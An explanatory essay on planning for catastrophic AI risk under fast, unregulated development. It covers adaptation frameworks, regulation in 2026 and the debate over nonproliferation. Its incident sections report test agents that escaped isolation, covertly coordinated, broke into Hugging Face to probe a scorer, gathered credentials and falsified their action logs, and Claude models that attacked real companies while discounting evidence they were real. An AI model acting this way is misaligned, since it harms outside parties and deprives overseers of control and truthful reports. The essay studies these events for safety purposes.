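# Building resilience to catastrophic AI risk when development is fast and unregulated

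## What does it mean to plan for fast, unregulated AI development?

Societal resilience is an approach to AI risk that focuses more on the society around an AI system than on the system itself. Most AI safety work tries to make the systems safe. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and test them before release. People who work on resilience assume that some of these safeguards will fail. They want hospitals and power companies to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers find them, DNA manufacturers to check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments to rehearse restoring essential services. Many also want to use trustworthy AI systems for defense. They are most concerned about catastrophic harms, such as mass loss of life, the collapse of services that a whole country depends on, or a lasting loss of human control over AI.

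Some versions of the approach assume that AI progress stays fast, that no binding rule limits what developers may build, and that some of the resulting systems do serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems go rogue. Fast progress leaves less time to prepare for a new capability. Without a binding limit, someone will probably build any capability that can be built, however dangerous it is. A country could have many AI laws, on privacy or accident reporting for example, and still lack such a limit if none of them stopped a company from training a more dangerous model. People disagree about whether the evidence shows that the world of late 2026 fits these assumptions. The assumption of harm is easier to accept. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), frontier AI will probably cause some incidents even with safeguards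 in place.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model write thousands of scam emails, each tailored to its victim. The model may be working as its makers designed it. A rogue AI is a system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their effective control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A system that escaped for a weekend before its operators shut it down would count as rogue, but would be far less serious than that scenario.

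An aligned AI reliably does what its developers and users legitimately intend. A model that helps a terrorist as asked is not aligned, because the terrorist's intent is not legitimate. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are public. People who have a copy can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and the publisher cannot recall it.

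### Forecast, planning case or preference

People adopt the premise for different reasons, and some adopt it because they expect it to be true. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They conclude that reducing risk will take more than aligning models and restricting their spread, and they call resilience the most neglected defense. However, they expect AI to affect society more slowly than its capabilities improve, because people and organizations take time to change. That would give defenders more time than the capabilities alone suggest.

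The premise can also serve as a planning case, an unwelcome future worth preparing for even if it is not the most likely one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that even prevention with a reliability of around 99% is unlikely to contain everything. For example, if 100 independent attempts to do harm each meet a safeguard that works 99% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Mengesha proposes testing candidate policies against hundreds of plausible futures and preferring those that hold up in many of them. The case for this kind of planning requires only that binding limits might never come. Mengesha still regards prevention as the best investment against existential risk.

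Finally, some people would prefer no binding limits at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this position in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject nonproliferation, meaning lasting efforts to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also object on principle, arguing that a liberal state needs a justification that people of differing views could accept before it restricts what they may do, and that predictions of AI catastrophe do not yet supply one.

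An effective treaty capping AI development would refute the forecast that development will be fast and unregulated. Planning for that outcome would still make sense, because treaties can break down, while anyone who preferred it would be dismayed by the treaty. Confusing the forecast with the plan or the preference also carries some risk, because predicting that no rule will come can discourage the people who might otherwise have brought one about.

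The choice of position also affects which measures make sense. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list measures that should help whatever AI turns out to be, including early-warning systems, defenses against known threats and protections for whistleblowers. They treat the open release of powerful models separately. Open release would give more defenders good tools and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but it might make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever arose. They still recommend it, cautiously and with a readiness to change course. Someone preparing for the worst has strong reason to build early-warning systems but much less reason to promote open release. The planning case therefore requires the fewest assumptions, but it also supports fewer measures than the other positions do.

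### Changing the capability or changing the harm

Resilience measures differ from most AI safety work in where they act. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace the path to harm through five steps:

1. Development: someone builds an AI capability.
2. Diffusion: the capability becomes available to various users.
3. Use: someone uses it, or it operates, in a way that could cause harm.
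4. Initial harm: the use has its immediate bad effect, such as a break-in to a company's network.
5. Impact: wider damage follows, in lives, money or national security.

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish adaptation from capability-modifying measures, which affect how AI capabilities are developed or diffused. Training a model to refuse certain requests is capability-modifying, as is releasing it only to selected customers. Adaptation takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and reduces the harm that follows. The distinction comes from climate policy, where cutting emissions reduces warming and building flood defenses limits the damage from the warming that still happens.

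Jamie Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares adapting to AI with improving road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and cars were not getting slower. Seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags made crashes more survivable, while speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drunk driving altered how people drove. The comparison suggests that adaptation can work but may be slow, since motor vehicles had been spreading for most of a century before deaths began to fall.

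Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on capability-modifying measures alone. First, falling costs put a given capability within reach of more developers. Training GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, safeguards fail, because some developers leave them out, users find ways around them, and thieves may steal the model. Third, restrictions limit good uses as well as bad ones. A model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist working on a vaccine. Adaptation can reduce this loss, since a society that can cope with a capability has less need to restrict it. Bernardi and colleagues nonetheless present adaptation as a complement to work on the models, and they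 recommend that companies test their systems before deployment and release them in stages.

Within adaptation they separate measures by the step they act on. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. Defense accepts that the use will occur and tries to keep it from causing the initial harm. Remedy accepts the initial harm and limits what comes of it. Although they do not put it in mathematical form, their scheme fits a simple product:

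expected impact = N × p × L

Here N is the expected number of harmful uses, p is the probability that such a use causes its initial harm, and L is the average loss once it has. Avoidance lowers N, defense lowers p, and remedy lowers L. Because the terms multiply, halving each of them cuts the expected impact to an eighth, even if no single layer is perfect. But cheap AI agents might raise N a hundredfold. And no remedy can reduce L for the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, so only avoidance and defense can lower their expected impact.

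### One hospital attack, step by step

On October 26, 2026, a cyberattack hit the University of New Mexico Health System, which has the state's only burn unit, children's hospital and Level 1 trauma center. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reports that employees received phone alerts telling them to turn off and unplug every desktop computer. For about two hours, ambulances went to other health systems in Albuquerque and Santa Fe, and outpatient surgeries stopped for the rest of the day. The health system also canceled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients and Close Clinics* (2026). The case illustrates the steps, whatever tools the attackers had.

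Avoidance would have had to work before anyone attacked. The options include international agreements that help police trace and prosecute attackers, and making staff names and contact details harder to collect, so that a would-be intruder has fewer people to deceive. Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance because, although it follows the crime, it is meant to deter people beforehand. The threat of punishment works on criminals who fear prison, but it is hard to see how it would work on a rogue AI. Avoidance in that case probably means denying the AI the access, money and equipment it needs.

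Defense takes effect once someone tries to break into a system. A hospital can train its staff to recognize fraudulent emails, require a second proof of identity at login, limit how many people can access sensitive systems, and promptly fix known flaws, which AI can help find. If these measures work, the attack does not affect patients.

The public saw remedies in New Mexico, where ambulances could go elsewhere and the health system was bringing its computers back by late afternoon. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) describes a similar incident shortly before at a small hospital in Falls City, Nebraska. The hospital sent critical patients elsewhere, worked on paper while it replaced its computers and network, and kept its emergency room open. Other remedies need preparation years in advance. For example, backup power keeps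 equipment running, and copies of data on disconnected storage let a hospital rebuild its systems without paying a ransom.

The categories overlap a little. Unplugging the desktops was a remedy if the initial harm was the break-in, and a defense if the initial harm was the loss of the hospital's data or equipment. Either way, it also took away tools that doctors and nurses used. Similarly, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that a government that might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain a rogue AI should first make sure that its people could survive the shutdown.

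Diverting ambulances also depended on the neighboring hospitals being open. It would not have worked if all of them had been attacked at once, and AI systems that can do human work much faster and in parallel make simultaneous attacks easier to imagine. Most existing experience is of single, local incidents, so success in coping with them is weak evidence about a catastrophe.

### What resilience means, and how far anyone has tested it

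Adaptation has to continue as threats change. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a cycle of three steps: identifying and assessing the risks that AI creates or worsens, identifying and assessing possible responses, and carrying out the best responses and measuring whether they work. The results inform the next assessment. Information for the cycle can come from before a system exists (such as records of large training runs), from tests before its release, from usage data, and from incidents. The last step is often the slowest. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. With AI, defenders may have only what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer to act in, which is the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and that capability becoming widely available.

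For Bernardi and colleagues, resilience is a society's capacity to carry out this cycle. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean the ability of a society's systems to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login helps an organization resist a cyberattack. Dividing its network into sealed compartments lets it absorb a break-in, because an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. Offline backups help it recover, and sharing incident reports helps it adapt so that it is less vulnerable to the next attack. The broader definition is useful because it covers the whole sequence, including the period during a shock when essential services still have to run.

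Under both definitions, a society is resilient to particular threats rather than in general, as *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) emphasizes. A country with excellent hospital backups may be helpless against a new virus. Weakness in one area can also undo strength in another. Bengio and colleagues cite Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

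Bengio and colleagues call existing efforts "uneven and largely untested." Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that this kind of preparation reduces vulnerability and speeds recovery. But there is little concrete evidence on how well most of the measures work against threats involving AI, and their examples draw on precedents from before AI was a factor. This is a serious gap for a strategy meant to work when prevention has failed. The measures may still work, and some would be worth having against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics.

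Anyone who proposes to rely on resilience has to show that fast, unregulated development is likely enough to plan around, and that efforts to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would fail. They also have to work out whether AI helps defenders more than attackers as it improves, and whether the answer is the same for computer networks as for engineered diseases. Another question is whether people could contain a system that escaped control, and whether they could trust other AI systems to help. Someone must also decide which defenses to build, pay for them, and show that the money would not do more good if spent pursuing an agreed and verified pause.

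## How well does that assumption fit the world of late 2026?

The assumption combines claims about speed, law and harm, and each could be true without the others. For example, a government could cap the most dangerous capabilities while the rest of the field advanced quickly, and an industry that moved slowly could still cause a disaster.

### Speed

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability have improved by about 6 points a year. GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, so the best score rises by a little less than twice that gap each year. The rise has been roughly linear, but it can still bring sudden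 changes in practice, because a gain of a few points may be enough for a model to complete an attack without help.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. (At its trend of 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months, not four, to gain 8 points, so it may have moved faster than its trend in that period.) Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025. The lag is longer in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

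The lag matters because nobody can monitor or cut off the users of a downloaded model. When defenders first see a dangerous hacking skill in a closed model, they have perhaps six months before anyone can run a model with that skill privately, and more people can afford to do so as prices fall. Six months is enough for a software company to fix many flaws, but probably not for a hospital to buy and install new computers. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the lag, since a model may do well on tests and badly in a real network, but the error would have to be large for the true lag to be years.

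### Rules without a ceiling

AI developers face many rules in late 2026, but few, if any, stop a company from building a more dangerous model.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that keeps a voluntary window for giving the US government early access to models with advanced hacking ability. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order explicitly bars interpreting this as a licensing or clearance requirement. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to the president asking him to publish the review framework, which the administration had kept confidential.

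On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the promises "morally binding," but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce them.

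The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies accepted those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to hold the board review by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline. A critical audit might embarrass a company into delaying a model, but the accord sets no penalty for ignoring an auditor.

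Congress has not filled the gap. Trump opposes federal legislation, lawmakers disagree about what it should contain, and a bill to ban superintelligence has not become law. At the state level, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law limits how capable developers may make their AI systems.

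The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. For the largest models, these include managing systemic risks. A recent package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the act but not these duties (National Law Review). The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Enforcement has begun modestly. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the AI Office, which contains the unit, made its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for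 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The power to keep a model off the market is close to a binding limit, and it is the best legal evidence against the assumption. However, it applies only to models that companies offer in Europe, and the AI Act sets no point at which development must stop, so a developer could train a more dangerous model and use it only internally. An unreleased model carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

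### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It intended the agents to work offline and without contact with one another.

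Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, counts more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

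Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw in question offered no way in. They had worked out the hidden data by other means, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. METR's investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get around. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve their scores.

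The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had breached four other services and that the incident was costing OpenAI millions.

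People had several chances to stop it. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July a security team rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board. The people in charge did not understand what the agents had been using the board for, and the agents soon made another. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

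METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it delegated most of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable." OpenAI could also redact confidential details. The approximate numbers are probably sound, but the motives of the agents in the transcripts are less certain, because the evidence for them comes largely from what those agents wrote while they worked.

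### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in about 141,000 test runs, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

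- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Its written reasoning recognized that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
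- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

By the end of July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations in the original disclosure. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its own prompts had misled the models. It revised that judgment in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded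 that its models had read the evidence selectively and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Fixing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, but not another that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

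### Rogue, or only reckless?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were rogue in the basic sense because they defied OpenAI's intentions and escaped its control, at least from July 8, when they rebuilt the message board, until July 19, when OpenAI began to shut the tests down. Anthropic's cases are more borderline. Its models were trying to break into a target, as the company had asked, but they broke into the wrong ones and nobody was watching.

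People who worry about rogue AI usually have in mind a system with lasting goals of its own, which would keep pursuing them after its task ended and resist attempts to stop it. That would be worse than the 2026 incidents, none of which clearly shows such a system. The agents at OpenAI were working toward a passing score. Anthropic found no coordination between its models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal what they had done.

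Still, some of what happened at OpenAI was worse than "reckless" suggests. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to gain information for the rest. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A system with hostile goals might do all of these things, but these agents did them in an attempt to pass a test.

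The behavior also had ordinary causes. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, and that this cheating became more common over one training run. Other developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so they should expect similar problems. Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing.

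Hugging Face had to evict the intruders whatever their motive, but the motive matters more for predicting what happens next. An agent trying to score well on a test has no reason to continue once the test is over, whereas one with lasting goals might hide and wait. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

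All these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, with safeguards reduced or removed and with models that had been told to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and its later search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. But its first search had missed one of the four incidents, and at least two victims did not know that anyone had broken in. The true number of incidents may therefore be higher, especially at developers that have not looked for them.

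### Restraint without a law

Some evidence from the same months counts against the assumption. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and put off the release of a model called Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had separately shelved the planned October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by several weeks.

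OpenAI gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra when no law required it to, which we would not expect if companies were simply racing. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed the public frontier only briefly. A competitor with lower standards could have released a model like GPT-6.1 Astra without breaking any rule on capability.

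Courts and prosecutors may be harder to ignore. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Duball describes a class action in which the plaintiffs rely on a California law against unauthorized access to computers and reject the defense that the agents acted autonomously. Investors have reason to pay attention, since Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

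If courts make developers pay for harm their agents cause, companies will have a financial reason not to build systems they cannot control. Liability would then be a form of regulation, even without a new statute. But the law on harm by autonomous agents is unsettled and these cases could take years, so it is too early to count on this. Liability is also weakest against the worst outcomes, because a company can lose no more than it owns, however large the catastrophe. And an American judgment may have little effect on a developer abroad that has already published its model's weights.

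### How firmly each part holds

The claim that AI development is fast is the best supported. Two years of measurements back it, and the pauses so far have lasted weeks, while the frontier has been advancing for years. The claim would become a poor basis for planning only if several leading developers halted at once for much longer.

The claim about law is accurate for December 2026 if it means that no binding rule caps capability. But "unregulated" is inaccurate, because California imposes reporting duties and the European Commission has the power to restrict a model. The claim about law is also the one most likely to become outdated, since a single serious accident could change what Congress is willing to pass. The White House reached its accord with the companies less than three months after the Hugging Face attack. It is reasonable to assume there will be no cap when deciding what to build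 in 2027, but plans for the 2030s should allow for other possibilities too.

AI systems have slipped out of their operators' control for days and damaged organizations that had nothing to do with them. The damage so far has been stolen data, exposed credentials and the cost of cleaning up, with no known deaths and no loss of an essential service. Hospitals and software companies therefore have good reason to prepare for capable agents that disregard limits in pursuit of a task. The case for preparing against an AI that hides for months and pursues its own ends still rests mainly on theory and laboratory tests.

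## Why not simply keep dangerous AI from spreading?

Preparing every hospital, water company and software maker for attacks is slow and expensive. It would be simpler to keep the most dangerous AI systems away from people who would misuse them. Governments have long controlled the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and attacks with these weapons have been rare. Some prominent people in AI want similar controls on AI.

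### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an unusually detailed case for keeping dangerous AI from spreading. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They think that major powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but that nobody can count on deterring terrorists. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had limited expertise, yet they killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group with an expert AI adviser could do far more harm.

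They also believe that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, so giving everyone the same AI would help attackers more than defenders. They therefore want to keep models with skills in these areas away from terrorist groups and small hostile states, and propose three kinds of control.

Compute security means knowing where the advanced AI chips are. A seller would need a license that named the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also measure how long signals take to arrive from several known places and use those times to work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could then shut down if a smuggler had moved it.

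Information security means protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) and the research behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to be able to prevent theft by well-funded terrorists and leaks by employees acting on principle. They do not expect companies to stop a major power's best spies, because the necessary measures would take years and drive away many of the companies' foreign researchers. They also want countries to agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

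Model safeguards, or AI security, deal with people who use a model through its developer's service. Developers would filter inputs and outputs, check who their customers are, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after proving her identity. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume that a developer shared responsibility if someone used its model to cause major harm.

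Hendrycks and colleagues expect each of these controls to let some things through, and rely on the others to catch them. Some chips already get past the controls. Trade data reported by Epoch AI suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A terrorist group could not buy or run nearly that many chips, but it might not need that many.

### Why a dangerous skill gets cheaper

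In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner agrees that AI could make it much easier to kill large numbers of people, that some people would try, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she does not think restricting access indefinitely would work, and she thinks a serious attempt would greatly damage people's freedom.

Her argument depends on distinguishing two policy targets. A frontier target is the best AI in the world at any given time. Building it keeps getting more expensive, so only a few companies can do it and a government can monitor them. A fixed-capability target is a particular skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The first model with that skill may be very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls every year. Preventing terrorism means controlling fixed capabilities, because a terrorist needs only a model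 that is good enough, not the best in the world.

The cost of training a model of a given capability falls partly because chips improve and partly because researchers find ways to use less computing. Many of them publish their code, data and methods. People also find ways to get more out of existing models. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several, such as letting a model use more computing on each problem or connecting it to better tools. One technique for using more computing let a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Once someone has worked out a good arrangement of tools and instructions, others can copy it for free. These gains are limited, since excellent tools don't make a weak model strong, and many of the most impressive results used models at or near the frontier.

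Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch large uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. Toner thinks AI has developed this way, though nuclear technology has not. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models for a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

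### From $10,000 to $10

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

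If the price of a task starts at C₀ and falls 13-fold every year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C₀ / 13^t

If prices fall 13-fold each year, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost $10 in about 2.7 years (ln(1,000) / ln(13)). Almost anyone could then afford by 2029 an attack that only a well-funded group could afford in 2026.

The decline slows over time, which the average doesn't show. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The right-hand column of the table assumes that the decline slows steadily from the first rate to the second and then stays there.

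| Time from now | Price at a steady 13-fold a year | Price if the fall is fast at first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 months | $2,800 | $1,400 |
| 1 year | $770 | $270 |
| 2 years | $59 | $29 |
| 2.7 years | $10 | $10 |

Both columns end at the same price, but after one year the price in the right-hand column is only about a third of the price in the left. If dangerous skills follow this pattern, defenders have the least time when a skill is new, which is also when they know the least about it.

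These are prices for using a model. Someone must first train it, which costs far more, and an attacker must then get access to it, either by downloading a copy or by getting around the safeguards on a company's service. So we can't predict from the calculation when a dangerous skill will become available to attackers. It only suggests how quickly people could afford to use the skill after that. Training gets cheaper too, but perhaps not as fast. In the GPT-3 example from Bernardi and colleagues, the cost of training fell about tenfold in two years, whereas a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of use comes to 169-fold over the same period.

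Other ways of measuring give very different answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that prices fall by anywhere from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the listed prices of 3,208 models, adjusted for quality, roughly halved each year. At that rate our $10,000 task would take more than nine years to reach $10. The Epoch AI figure is probably closer to what matters here, because an attacker can choose the cheapest model that works. But Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models produce so much more text for each task. A cyberattack is a long task, and none of Epoch AI's five benchmarks measures hacking, so 2.7 years is a rough guide at best. But even if prices only halved each year, they would fall enormously over the life of a restriction meant to last for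 decades.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues that if dangerous skills are going to spread anyway, society should make good use of the time before they do. People can learn from frontier models what criminals and terrorists will be able to do later.

The adaptation buffer is the time between the first clear warning of a capability and its wide availability. Developers and governments can lengthen it by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping the most capable models private for longer. Toner supports limited delays of this kind. Researchers can also lengthen it by getting better at predicting what models will soon be able to do, so that the warning comes earlier. Toner praises the AI companies that have run trials to measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. She thinks the buffer for models that help novices produce known pathogens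 had already begun by 2025.

Suppose that researchers predict a new hacking skill six months before the first frontier model acquires it, and that open-weight models catch up six months after that, which is roughly their current lag in hacking. The buffer is then 12 months. A water company that needs three years to replace its control computers, and starts on the first day, will be exposed for the last two:

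exposed time = upgrade time − buffer = 36 − 12 = 24 months

Delaying the open-weight models by another six months would reduce the exposed time to 18 months. Predicting the skill six months earlier would help the water company just as much without restricting anyone. But a prediction helps only if people act on it, and a water company may not spend millions based on a forecast.

Three years may even be optimistic. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some infrastructure runs for years or decades without security fixes. The operator may be unable to switch it off, the company that wrote the software may have gone out of business, or the old equipment may work only with old software. No realistic buffer will be long enough for operators to replace all of it.

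A year is still enough time for software companies to fix their most widely used programs and for operators to disconnect equipment that does not need to be online. Toner suggests building the best available models into defensive software before attackers have anything comparable, which was also the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. She also wants governments to plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. The slower upgrades are worth finishing even if they come late, because the water company will face other attackers after the first ones.

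Nobody can be sure how long a buffer will last. Toner worries that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The improvements that Goemans and colleagues describe make this a realistic concern. Testing a model before release cannot fully rule this out, because testers do not know what tools people will later invent for the model.

### The objection to a single chokepoint

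In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends entirely on one chokepoint, access to the AI. Resilience spreads defenses across society, so one failure does less damage.

The three kinds of control that Hendrycks and colleagues propose can fail together. Once someone publishes a model's weights, information security can no longer protect them, and users can strip out the model's refusals and run it without filters. Chip controls would then limit only how many copies a person could run. That would help, since an attacker with ten AI agents is less dangerous than one with ten thousand, but the attacker would still have access to the model's skills. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could also defeat the controls. A country that had relied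 on them would then be in serious trouble, because it would have neglected its other defenses.

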